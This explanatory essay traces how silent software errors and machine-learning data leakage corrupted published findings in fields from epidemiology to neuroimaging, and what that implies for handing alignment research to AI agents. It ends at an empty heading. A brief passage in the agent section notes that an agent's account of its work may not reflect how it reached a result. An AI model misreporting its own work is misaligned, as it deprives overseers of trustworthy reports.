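# How errors from AI research tools spread through science, and what this means for automating alignment research

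## How a faulty tool can change a finding unnoticed

In 2013 a student named Yang Yang Hu tried to replicate a five-year-old paper on American elections and found that one variable had the wrong sign. Andrew Gelman, the Columbia University statistician who had co-written the paper, immediately published a correction that disowned everything in its crucial section. Gelman explained that the mistake was easy to miss because the results had "seemed perfectly reasonable" (Nuzzo, 2015, *Fooling Ourselves*).

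Most scientific results now pass through software several times before publication. A *research pipeline* is the chain of steps from reading the literature and collecting data to the analysis and the published claim. Statistical packages, spreadsheets, short scripts and AI systems all do parts of this work, and a fault in any of them can change the published claim. Gelman's wrong sign was a *silent error*, a mistake that produces a plausible result and no warning. *Software Uncertainty in Integrated Environmental Modelling* (2013) describes a similar concept, "silent faults", which change the output without causing an error message, an absurd value or an unusual running time.

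A *shared error* is one mistake that affects many studies because they use the same tool, data or model. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that tend to occur together, so agreement between two checks is weaker evidence than it seems. Shared errors are an extreme case of correlated errors, but two programs that share no code can also have correlated errors, for instance if both programmers learned the same wrong formula.

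### Error rate, reach and time to detection

The harm a faulty tool does is roughly the product of how often it errs (its error rate), how many studies use it each year (its reach) and how long the error lasts before someone finds it (the time to detection). For example, if a doctoral student's script spoils one analysis in ten and is used in ten studies before the student notices, it would produce one wrong finding. A standard package that spoils only one analysis in a thousand, but is used in 2,000 studies a year for 15 years, would produce thirty.

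Soergel (2015), in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*, notes that errors in BLOSUM62, a scoring table that biologists widely use to compare protein sequences, went unnoticed for fifteen years. Soergel argues that bugs disappear when many people read and test the code, and that merely running it does not have the same effect. Yet researchers often assume that a package their whole field uses must be free of bugs by now.

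Error rates are harder to estimate. To calculate how many errors affect one run of a program, Soergel multiplies five factors: the lines of code, the share of them that run, the errors per line, the chance that an error meaningfully changes the result, and the chance that the changed result looks plausible to the scientist. For a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis (100,000 lines, a fifth of them executed, ten errors per thousand lines, and 10% for each of the last two factors), the product is two errors per run. If errors occur at random at that average rate, about one run in seven has none, so Soergel slightly overstates the risk in concluding that a wrong output is practically certain. For a short program of 1,000 lines, written and tested with great care, the product is 0.05.

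Soergel admits that all these inputs are guesses, so neither total deserves much trust. One guess is that an erroneous result is more likely to look plausible if it comes from the well-tested program (50%) than from the large one (10%). Testing removes the bugs whose output looks absurd, so the errors that remain are more likely to look plausible.

### Why plausible errors last

A crash may stop work for an afternoon while somebody repairs the program, but no false number reaches a reader. Computer scientists make a related distinction between trapped errors, which halt a program immediately, and untrapped errors, which let it keep running in a damaged state. According to *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects* (2026), which concerns the engineering of a physics program, an untrapped error may cause a crash, silently corrupt the results, or have no effect until someone changes the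 compiler or moves the code to another machine. The program's developers say they always assume it contains defects they have not found.

*Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines* (Yamamoto, 2026) examined one such program. It analyses medical images and computes a detectability index, which measures how well an observer could tell images that contain a given object from images that do not. When the program fails, it typically returns a wrong number that is the right size, has the right units, and moves in the right direction when the radiation dose changes. The same defect can be obvious or go unnoticed, depending on the data. For example, the program divides by the strength of the image noise, which greatly magnifies rounding errors where the noise model falls almost to zero. If the fall is steep, the index comes out near 10²⁹, which anybody would notice because a sensible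 value is around one, but if the fall is gentler, the resulting index is believable.

Yamamoto then put six defects into a correct version of the program, one at a time. Three were real mistakes from code that an AI system had drafted for the project. For each defect, Yamamoto applied the check that most such programs include, which is to rerun the analysis and compare the output with a stored copy. The check caught none of the six and could not have, because Yamamoto recorded the stored copy with the defect already in place, as happens in practice when nobody has noticed the defect. A program can produce the same wrong result every time, so matching outputs do not show that it is correct. Tests against mathematical identities and against cases with known answers together found all six defects.

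People are also less likely to catch an error when it produces the result they expected. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on applicants for research posts at a large international economic organisation. The applicants did a coding task in which they could make a simple error, and were randomly assigned to versions where that error would lead to either an expected or an unexpected result. They were almost 20% more likely to detect the error when the result was unexpected.

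Even a small difference in how often checks catch expected and unexpected errors matters, because a finding is usually checked more than once and the effect compounds. Suppose each check catches 50% of the errors that give expected results and 60% of the errors that give unexpected ones. After three independent checks, 12.5% of the first kind remain and 6.4% of the second. If both kinds were equally common at the start, surviving errors that support existing beliefs outnumber the others by nearly two to one.

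Figures from ordinary scientific work show the same pattern, though they mix several causes. Nuzzo cites a 2004 study of 165 experiments discussed by members of three molecular biology laboratories. When results went against expectation, the scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment in 88% of cases, but they gave little or no scrutiny to results that fitted. Nuzzo also cites a 2011 analysis of the p-values in more than 250 psychology papers, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. More than one in ten of these values was wrong, and of the mistakes large enough to change a result's statistical significance, over 90% favoured the researchers' expectations. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran an automatic checker over more than 250,000 p-values and also found gross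 errors more often among results that the papers presented as significant.

Some of that imbalance probably comes from journals, which prefer significant results, and some perhaps from researchers rounding in the direction they hoped for. The experiment by Ferman and Finamor is cleaner evidence, because it randomly chose which applicants would see the odd result. But its participants were job candidates being tested. Scientists with a hypothesis to defend have more reason to leave a number they like unquestioned, so the effect in real research could well be larger.

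### Two studies, one tool

People usually check a doubtful finding by repeating the study, but how much that proves depends on whether the two studies' errors are independent. Suppose each study has a 0.05 probability of being wrong, the figure from Soergel's careful case. If their errors are independent, the probability that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400. Now suppose both studies use the same tool, and the only source of error is a 5% chance that the tool has a fault that spoils the finding. The probability that both are wrong is then 0.05, twenty times as high, and repeating the study has not lowered the risk.

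Most real pairs of studies lie somewhere between these extremes. To find the general formula, score each study 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The probability that both scores are 1 equals the product of the two failure rates plus the covariance of the scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together; *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the short proof. When both failure rates are p, the covariance is the correlation ρ times p(1−p), so the probability that both studies are wrong is

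p² + ρp(1−p).

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper on pooling the answers of several AI systems, offers a more intuitive picture. With probability ρ the systems share one fate, and otherwise they err independently. For two of them that gives ρp + (1−ρ)p², which is the same expression rearranged. With p = 0.05 the formula yields these values:

| Correlation ρ | Probability that both studies are wrong | Compared with independent errors | If the first study is wrong, chance that the second is wrong too |
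|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 1 time | 5% |
| 0.1 | about 0.007 | 2.9 times | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | about 0.026 | 10.5 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 times | 100% |

The last column matters most for judging claims that a finding "replicated". At ρ = 0.5, a second study would fail to expose a wrong first study slightly more than half the time.

Small correlations matter more as errors become rarer. At p = 0.05, a correlation of just over 0.05 doubles the risk of a joint error. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, studied the same problem in self-driving cars, where acceptable failure rates are very low. If two vision systems failed independently, engineers could demonstrate safety with far less test data, but a correlation of only 0.01 limits the saving to a factor of about 100. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes roughly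 as much data as testing the whole system directly. In their experiments, pairs of small image-recognition networks had error correlations of around 0.6 even when they had separate training data and different designs.

In one respect the formula makes independent studies look worse than they are. Two independent studies that both go wrong will often go wrong in different ways, and then their disagreement exposes them. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) analyses the engineering version, in which a system runs two copies of a computation and compares the outputs. A wrong answer gets through only if both copies make the identical mistake. Suppose the 5% divides evenly among ten different wrong answers. Two independent copies then agree on a wrong one with probability 10 × 0.005² = 0.00025. Two copies with a common fault still do so with probability 0.05, which is now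 200 times as high. (If the finding can only be yes or no, there is just one way to be wrong and the ratio stays at twenty.)

Replication with the same tool is therefore a weak test. It can expose a fluke in the sample or a mistake in data entry, but it reveals almost nothing about the tool. Likewise, repeating a method reveals little about whether the method is sound. Silberzahn and Uhlmann had found that noble-sounding German surnames help people into management. They report in *Many hands make tight work* (2015) that re-running their analysis gave the same result, but that the psychologist Uri Simonsohn found no connection when he applied a different, better method to the same data. Soergel would trust a computed result only after it has appeared several times with completely different software and methods. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls more generally for independent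 methods "with different failure modes".

Philosophers call this idea the variety of evidence thesis, and it has exceptions. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes consider an experimental set-up that may be biased towards positive results, as a drug trial might be under a sponsor's influence. Two positive reports from the same set-up make it more likely that the set-up is biased. But if a biased set-up would still separate true hypotheses from false ones better than an unbiased one (with a higher ratio of true to false positives), those two reports confirm the hypothesis more than positive reports from two different set-ups would. This exception is little help with the worst silent errors, where a tool returns the same answer whether or not the hypothesis is true, because such a tool cannot separate true hypotheses from false ones.

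### Handing research to AI agents

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes text and code in response to instructions. An AI agent is an LLM that takes many steps on its own, such as running code and experiments. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and can work for days or weeks without a person involved. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on testing whether they do. The main argument for delegating it to agents is speed. AI systems improve faster than universities and companies can train people to study them, and agents can run many experiments at once. If developers use AI to build stronger systems while people study safety by hand, the safety work falls behind. But a wrong conclusion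 in this field could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

Delegation also spreads any one error further, because thousands of studies can rely on the same model. It may delay detection too. Mo notes that agents produce far more than people can check, and that an agent's account of its work may not reflect how it reached a result. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that science corrects itself only when the people who check results are largely independent of the people who produce them. If one family of models does both jobs, Jeannot writes, the replication is "an echo". Jeannot offers no measurements to support this argument, and somewhat overstates the independence of human science, where laboratories may all use the same software package. Still, it seems right that using the same models for both jobs would make checks less independent.

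Language models, like people, are more likely to accept answers they expect. Experiments in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) show that a model adopts an outside source's error more often when the error matches an answer the model already leans towards. A test of whether a model notices a broken tool can therefore miss the most dangerous case if it uses arbitrary wrong values, because in that case the tool returns the same wrong answer the model already favours.

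## Research software that corrupted findings, 1990s to 2021

Before scientists used language models, ordinary software put wrong values into thousands of published papers. Five cases are documented well enough to show how each fault worked, how long it lasted, who noticed it and how much anyone could repair.

### A default setting in air-pollution studies

In the early 1990s epidemiologists began comparing a city's daily deaths with the level of particles in its air. The effect of particles is small, well under 1% more deaths for every extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre, and season and weather affect both deaths and pollution. To separate these influences, many researchers used a generalized additive model (GAM), a kind of regression that fits flexible curves to season and temperature. *New Problems for an Old Design* (Samet, Dominici and colleagues, 2002) reports that the method became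 very popular in the mid-1990s, once the statistics package S-Plus had a ready-made function for it.

The function reached its answer by repeated approximation. It estimated the effect of pollution, then the curve for season, then the curve for temperature, each time fitting what the other parts had left unexplained, and then repeated the cycle. By default it stopped after ten rounds, or sooner if a round barely changed the fit. When pollution follows the seasons, the early rounds attribute some seasonal deaths to pollution, and later rounds gradually correct this. The default settings stopped the function too soon, so its estimate of pollution's effect was too high.

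In *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002) measured the fault on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. Starting from Pittsburgh's records for 1987 to 1994, they generated 1,000 artificial series of daily deaths in which 10 extra micrograms raised mortality by 0.51%. The default settings overestimated this effect by 36% on average. Much stricter settings, with up to 1,000 rounds, cut the bias to 7%, and a more conventional regression had a bias of 2%. The percentage error was largest when the true effect was smallest, so the function was particularly unsuited to studying air pollution, whose effects are small.

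The team then reanalysed real data from the 90 largest American cities. The published estimate had been a 0.41% rise in deaths per 10 micrograms. It fell to 0.27% with strict settings and to 0.21% with the conventional regression, so the original was about 1.5 to 2 times what it should have been. The drop from 0.41 to 0.27 is nearly three times the original estimate's standard error of 0.05. A standard error measures chance variation in the data and does not include error from a calculation that stopped early.

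In the same year, another group reported a separate fault in the same function. It could understate standard errors, and stricter settings did not fix this.

Nobody knows exactly how many papers were wrong. Dominici and colleagues found 128 articles on GAMs from the previous eight years in a medical database, but these came from several fields and some may have used other software. They state that using the default settings was standard practice in environmental epidemiology until they investigated. At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency was reviewing its limits on particles and relied heavily on these studies. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004), in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*, recall that the news drew in policy makers and the press as well as scientists. It also delayed the agency's review.

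Correction went fairly well. The makers of S-Plus tightened the defaults, and anyone who still had the data could repeat an analysis with a few settings changed. The estimated number of deaths fell, but all three versions of the 90-city analysis gave strong evidence for the main conclusion that particles raise the death rate.

### Protein structures in mirror image

A software error invalidated the conclusions of Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute. In 2001 the laboratory published the first complete structure of a type of bacterial protein that pumps substances out of cells. Such pumps help bacteria and tumours resist drugs. The laboratory used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers work out the positions of atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. Small differences between paired measurements indicate which of two mirror-image structures is correct. A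 program written in the laboratory swapped the members of each pair, so the published structure was the mirror image of the real one.

Gawrylewski reports in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that the fault lay in about ten lines of code. Chang used the program and the first structure in four more studies, up to 2005. All five papers depended on the same ten lines, so the later ones could not have exposed the error in the first, though readers might have seen them as growing support for the 2001 result.

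Some specialists doubted the structure from the start. Biochemical experiments on related proteins pointed to a different arrangement, and Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London told Gawrylewski that colleagues there knew the structure was wrong "but couldn't prove why". They had no other complete structure to compare it with. In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a sharper picture of a related protein, which clearly conflicted with Chang's. Chang traced the conflict to the program, and that December *Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006) withdrew three papers from *Science*. Retractions of the other two papers followed in other journals.

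Only one laboratory used the program, but other scientists had cited the five papers 729 times. Retraction removed the false structures from the record but could not undo work that other groups had already based on them. Chang apologised specifically to researchers who had reached incorrect results by using the structures.

### Brain scans of people doing nothing

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which researchers treat as a sign of brain activity. Each image consists of many thousands of small cubes called voxels. If researchers test every voxel separately, many will seem active by chance, so they usually look for clusters of active voxels instead. The software keeps the voxels that pass a preliminary threshold (commonly p = .01 or the stricter p = .001), joins neighbouring ones into clusters and calculates how large a cluster could arise by chance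 alone. It reports only clusters larger than this. The cut-off is supposed to ensure that, when there is no real activity to detect, only 5% of analyses report any cluster.

To calculate the cut-off, the software needs a description of the noise. Signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, so noise forms clumps too. The standard methods assumed that this similarity fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve, which quickly drops to almost nothing, and that it fades at the same rate everywhere in the brain. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) explains that both assumptions are false. In real scans the similarity has a long tail, meaning that signals in voxels some way apart still rise and fall together. Noise therefore forms larger clumps than the methods predict, and some exceed the cut-off and are counted as brain activity. A lax preliminary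 threshold makes this worse, probably because it lets through large clumps whose size depends more on the long tail.

Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson had exposed the problem in a 2016 paper, *Cluster failure*, by testing the software on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task, or compared one random group with another. There was no real effect to find, so any "activation" was a false positive. They ran about three million group analyses and, for each combination of settings, calculated the share that reported at least one cluster. That share should have been 5%, but it reached 70% with the worst combinations. At the p = .001 threshold it was much lower, though still usually above 5%.

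Requiring a stricter final significance level would not have helped much. When Eklund and colleagues lowered it from 5% to 1%, false positives fell by about 30% instead of the expected 80%.

A permutation test avoids both faulty assumptions by estimating the noise from the scans themselves. It shuffles the group labels many times, records the largest cluster after each shuffle, and uses those sizes to set the cut-off. In two-group comparisons, this gave the correct false-positive rate of 5%. It sometimes failed in single-group analyses, where the test flips the signs of the data instead of shuffling labels, which is valid only if the noise is symmetrical.

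Critics questioned whether the resting scans were free of effects. They objected that Eklund's team had assigned every person the same imaginary task with the same timing, so a habit that many people share in the scanner could look like a response to it. In the 2018 paper, the researchers tried new designs, including one that randomised the timing for each person, but the false-positive rates did not improve. The objection did have some merit for the permutation test. Traces of physiological processes seemed to create consistent patterns in the single-group analyses, especially in scans from Oulu in Finland, and the test reached a 5% false-positive rate on every data set only after the researchers cleaned the scans and looked for both increases and decreases. The same cleaning did not fix the standard method they tried it on. Data with no effect are hard to obtain, but impurities in the data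 cannot explain the main result.

### A bug that attracted users

While testing the packages, the team also found a programming bug in 3dClustSim, a tool in the AFNI package that simulates noise to estimate how large a cluster can arise by chance. The bug made large chance clusters seem rarer than they are, so the tool's p-values were too low. AFNI's developers fixed the bug in May 2015, after it had been there for 15 years.

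*Big problems for common fMRI thresholding methods* (2015), a post by Stanford University neuroscientists who work on reproducibility, describes a growing number of papers that did most of their analysis in one of the two rival packages, SPM or FSL, and then switched to AFNI's tool for this one step. The post suggests that researchers switched because the tool gave "better results". This is an impression, not a count, but the mechanism is plausible. Researchers who try several tools and keep the one with the most significant findings will drift towards a tool that errs in their favour, so the error itself leads more people to use the tool.

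Fixing the bug did not bring AFNI's false-positive rate down to 5%, because the wrong assumptions about noise remained. Many papers did not give the software version, so readers could not tell which results the bug had affected.

### How many brain studies were wrong?

*Cluster failure* questioned the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the number ever published. Nichols publicly regretted the figure and worked out a better one in a research blog post, NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). About 80% of the 40,000 papers contained original data. Of those, 59% corrected for the number of tests, 79% of the corrected studies used clusters, and 24% of the cluster studies used a threshold of .01 or laxer. Multiplying these shares leaves about 3,500 papers. The journal at first declined to print a correction, saying that the authors wanted to change an interpretation, not a fact,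 but it later agreed. By 2018, Eklund and colleagues estimated that at least 10% of 23,000 studies had used the problematic threshold.

Lax thresholds were much more common in studies that used FSL than in those that used SPM. In the sample of 480 studies behind the 24% figure, 53 of the 68 FSL studies had a threshold of .01 or laxer, compared with 28 of the 298 SPM studies. FSL's default was close to .01 at the time so, as in the air pollution studies, many researchers probably never chose the setting that undermined their results.

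The 70% false-positive rate is how often an analysis reports something when there is nothing to find. The share of reported findings that are false also depends on how many studies look for effects that exist, so even among the exposed papers it need not be 70%. Take 100 studies with the worst settings, and suppose they detect real effects 90% of the time. If 80 of them examine real effects, they produce 72 true findings and 14 false ones, so 16% of the findings are false. If only 20 examine real effects, they produce 18 true findings and 56 false ones, so 76% are false. The 70% also counts any analysis with at least one false cluster, so a paper could report five genuine clusters and one spurious one. Nichols thought that strong effects would probably survive and that weak ones might be noise.

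Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests. Some of these used a rule of thumb that accepts any cluster above a small fixed size, and Eklund's team had found false-positive rates of up to 90% for a rule of this kind. Skipping the correction was an older practice, and it was both more common and less reliable than the faulty cluster method.

The three main packages now all offer permutation tests, which helps future studies (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2017, *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al*). Little could be done for past studies, because most authors had published pictures of their results without sharing the underlying data. Other settings may also matter. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster failure*, point out that the results depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the scans, a setting the 2016 paper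 had not varied.

### Chemistry scripts that depended on the computer

Chemists often identify an unknown molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). They measure its chemical shifts, which are values that depend on the surroundings of each atom, and check whether they match the shifts calculated for a proposed structure. In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published a guide to this procedure, with Python scripts to do the calculation.

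The scripts combined two kinds of file for each version of the molecule, pairing them by their position in two lists. Python returns such lists in alphabetical order on some computers but not on others. A thread on Python's discussion forum, *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, gives a simplified example in which the description of item 1 ends up with the data for item 2. The developers had apparently tested the scripts on a system that sorts the files, where they worked.

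In the summer of 2019 Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, was checking the calculated shifts for compounds that the chemist Philip Williams's group had extracted from cyanobacteria. Luo's values did not match the group's. Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors* describes how students in Rui Sun's group, where Luo worked, then ran the scripts that calculated the shifts on their own computers and got different answers from different operating systems. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* reports that in one case Windows 10 and an older version of macOS produced the correct value, 173.2, while a newer macOS gave 172.7 and Ubuntu Linux gave 172.4. The largest of these errors is less than half of one percent, too small for a chemist to notice by looking.

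Reports of the number of affected papers ranged from more than 100, in the University of Hawaiʻi's *UH team finds glitch that could affect more than 100 scientific studies* (2019), to more than 150 over five years, in Chemistry World's *Chemistry’s reproducibility crisis that you’ve probably never heard of*. Vice counted 158 citations of the original guide, but some researchers who cited it never ran the scripts. Rob Keyzers in New Zealand told Vice that he was one of them. Others will have run the scripts on a computer that happened to sort the files. The true number is probably well below 158 and almost impossible to establish, because chemists rarely report their operating system.

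The repair was easy. Sun's corrected scripts sort the files and, according to ChemistryViews, warn the user about potential problems. Willoughby welcomed the discovery, and the journal published *Addendum* (2020) to the original guide. Researchers who had already published results from the original scripts had to decide for themselves whether to rerun their calculations.

### Genes that turned into dates

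Microsoft Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date, so the gene name SEPT2 becomes 2 September and MARCH1 becomes 1 March. Sometimes this happens when someone simply opens a file. Biologists warned of the problem in *BMC Bioinformatics* in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) scanned the supplementary files of 18 journals and found damaged names in 704 of the 3,597 papers that had gene lists in Excel, or 19.6%. The figure for *BMC Bioinformatics* was 13.8%. Most of the damaged files included another identifier from which a reader could recover the gene, but 166 did not.

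The 2016 paper attracted much attention, and members of its team expected the error to decline. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, checked papers from 2014 to 2020 and found it in 3,436 of 11,117, or 30.9%. The researchers concluded in The Conversation that the problem was getting worse, but their yearly figures do not really support that. The share was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020, and it stayed between 28% and 33% throughout. The overall rate was eleven percentage points higher than in the 2016 study, but the 2021 scan covered many more journals and also counted names that had turned into five-digit numbers, which is how Excel stores dates internally. Such numbers made up about 16% of the damaged files in a sample, enough to explain roughly five of the eleven points. The wider choice of journals presumably explains much of the rest. The error rate had therefore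 stayed about the same, despite two published warnings.

The warnings failed for several reasons. Excel gave no notice when it converted a name, and at that time users could not switch the conversion off. A few dozen damaged entries are hard to spot among thousands of rows, and neither reviewers nor editors were checking. Correcting one file did not protect the next, because every new student who opened a gene list could make the same mistake. Advice also went out of date. In 2016 Ziemann and colleagues reported that Google Sheets left gene names alone and that LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, did not. Abeysooriya and colleagues repeated the test five years later and found the reverse, so a biologist who had moved to Google Sheets in 2016 to avoid the errors would have been making them again by 2021.

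The committee that names human genes eventually renamed some that Excel was converting to dates, so SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. This solved only part of the problem. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable gene names across 104 groups of organisms, and many of the genes had kept their old names. Excel's behaviour also depends on the user's language, so the human gene AGO2 sometimes became 2 August, probably on computers set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese. *Gene Updater* reports that in June 2022, 28 of 81 newly published files with gene names still contained dates. In 2023 Microsoft gave Excel users a setting to turn the conversion off, but left the conversion on by default.

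These errors probably did little harm to the conclusions of the original papers, since only about 30 human genes and proteins out of some 44,000 were at risk. The harm falls on people who reuse the lists and lose those genes without knowing it. Of the five cases, this one has by far the most confirmed errors and perhaps the fewest false conclusions. Other spreadsheet mistakes have been more dangerous. The Conversation describes one in which a column of sample labels slipped by one row, and the resulting analysis helped justify the choice of drugs for patients in a clinical trial.

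### How the faults came to light

| Fault | How long it lasted | What exposed it | Papers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Plus default | Mid-1990s to 2002 | Artificial data with a known effect | Unknown |
| Chang's program | 2001 to 2006 | Another group's structure | 5, with 729 citations |
| fMRI cluster methods | More than 20 years, to 2015–16 | Scans with no real effect | About 3,500 |
| 3dClustSim bug | 15 years, to 2015 | Testing of the fMRI packages | Unknown |
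| NMR scripts | 2014 to 2019 | The same scripts on another computer | At most 158 |
| Excel dates | Known since 2004 | Inspection of published files | 3,436 confirmed |

Nobody found these faults through years of ordinary use. Finding them required comparing the output with something that did not depend on the faulty part: an answer known in advance, a second way of doing the calculation, or evidence from a different kind of experiment. This applies even to the Excel error, since a reader who spots that "2-Sep" is wrong is comparing it with what they know about gene names.

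Tests with a known answer are the most useful of these, since a tool's developers can run them before anyone relies on it. They can also be small. If a method has a false-positive rate of 50% instead of the intended 5%, ten analyses of data with no effect would give about five false positives. A sound method would give four or more in only about one in a thousand such tests. However, ten separate fMRI groups of 40 people would need 400 scans, which few laboratories could collect for a software test. According to the Stanford post, large public collections of scans made Eklund's work possible.

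Testing a tool on data with no effect can reveal only false positives. To check whether the tool measures the size of a real effect correctly, researchers need to plant an effect of known size in the data, as Dominici's team did. The equivalent for Chang's program would have been a run on a protein whose structure was already certain, which would probably have revealed the reversal in 2001.

A second calculation, like a replication, can catch an error only if it differs from the first in the part that is broken. Luo used the same scripts as Williams's group and found the fault only because it depended on the operating system, which was the one thing that differed.

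Contradictory evidence takes longer to resolve an error, because it shows that something is wrong without showing which side is at fault. Higgins had such evidence in 2001, and the matter took five years to settle. Several of the other faults also went a long time between the first warning and any general response. Excel's critics waited more than a decade for genes to be renamed. Discover's *Cluster Failure* points out that Eklund's group had published similar findings about fMRI years before 2016 without attracting much notice. It suggests that the 2016 paper drew more attention because it appeared in a more prestigious journal and contained the alarming claim about 40,000 studies, which the group then had to correct.

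## Machine learning in research: leaked data and contaminated reference sets, 2018 to 2024

The faults in these older tools lay in their code, their default settings or their assumptions about noise. Machine learning added another source of error, the example data from which a model learns its rules. If those data contain information the model should not have, the result can be wrong even when all the code runs as intended.

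Researchers usually split their data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they use to measure its accuracy. *Data leakage* happens when information about the answers reaches a model during training or tuning, which inflates its measured accuracy. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares leakage to giving away the answers before an exam.

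### Choosing variables before splitting the data

Suppose a researcher wants to predict which of 20 patients will fall ill, and has 10,000 yes-or-no measurements of each. The measurements are all random, so no model can do better than a coin toss. By luck, about 59 of them will match the outcome in at least 16 of the 20 patients. The researcher keeps those 59, splits the patients into ten for training and ten for testing, and has the model predict by majority vote. Because the 59 were chosen using all 20 patients, each matches the outcome for about 81% of the test patients on average, and a vote among them is right almost every time. The researcher reports near-perfect accuracy on ten "unseen" patients, but for new patients the model would be right half the time.

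Splitting the patients first solves the problem. Measurements that fit the ten training patients by luck are right for only about half of the test patients, so the test gives the true accuracy of about 50%. The two versions contain the same correct steps in a different order, so checking the code line by line would not reveal the error. Replication would not reveal it either, because a second team that recruited new patients and followed the same method would also report near-perfect accuracy, though with different measurements.

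*Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* describes a probable real case of data leakage. An earlier team had apparently used all its data to select genes linked to early birth, and only then split the data into training and test sets. The researchers who pointed this out had made the same mistake in their own study, and a reviewer told them about it. People and AI agents can easily make this mistake because many projects begin by searching a whole dataset for promising variables.

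### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted the known cases into eight kinds:

| Kind | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers measure accuracy on the training data |
| Joint preparation | They fill gaps or rebalance the data before splitting |
| Joint selection | They choose variables with the help of the test set |
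| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
| Illegitimate variable | A variable gives away the answer, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
| Data from the future | The training set contains later data than the test set |
| Related samples | The same patient is in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test set | The test leaves out some cases, such as borderline autism |

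Kapoor and Narayanan count an unrepresentative test set as leakage because, like other kinds of leakage, it makes a model look better than it is. Earlier work did not count it, and it does not give the model any of the answers.

Measured accuracy can be greatly inflated when related samples appear in both the training and test sets. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* cites an experiment that split one set of brain scans in two ways. Accuracy was 94% when image slices from one person could be in both sets, but 66% when all of a person's slices stayed together. Scans carry traces of the individual, such as head position and scanner noise, so a model can score well by recognising people from the training set.

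### How many papers have leakage?

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified problems in 294 papers. The running list on their website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Princeton University), had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its latest update in May 2024. Almost a quarter of these come from a single review in law, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers. *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* (Lyon, 2024), a Princeton news article, refers to thousands of erroneous papers, which is presumably an extrapolation.

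The list is a minimum, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. It cannot show how common leakage is, since it includes only reviews that found some. Reviews of single topics give a better idea, but they disagree. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* found leakage in 61 of 95 papers that tried to detect schizophrenia from electrical brain activity. The median best accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 brain-imaging studies as low risk. That rating relied on the studies' own descriptions of their methods, which can miss a great deal, as research on civil wars shows.

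### Predicting civil wars

Several political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 relevant papers and narrowed them to the 12 that predicted civil war, had a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only ones that claimed complex models were better. All four appeared in leading journals.

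One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two had wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values were already filled in, and another had used variables that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Leakage had inflated the simple models' scores too, but the complex models' scores rose more because complex models fit accidental patterns better.

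Disagreement between studies can expose independent errors, but leakage usually skews results in the same direction. Here, different mistakes led to the same false conclusion, so the papers seemed to confirm one another. According to the Princeton page, nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers alone.

### The cancer microbiome

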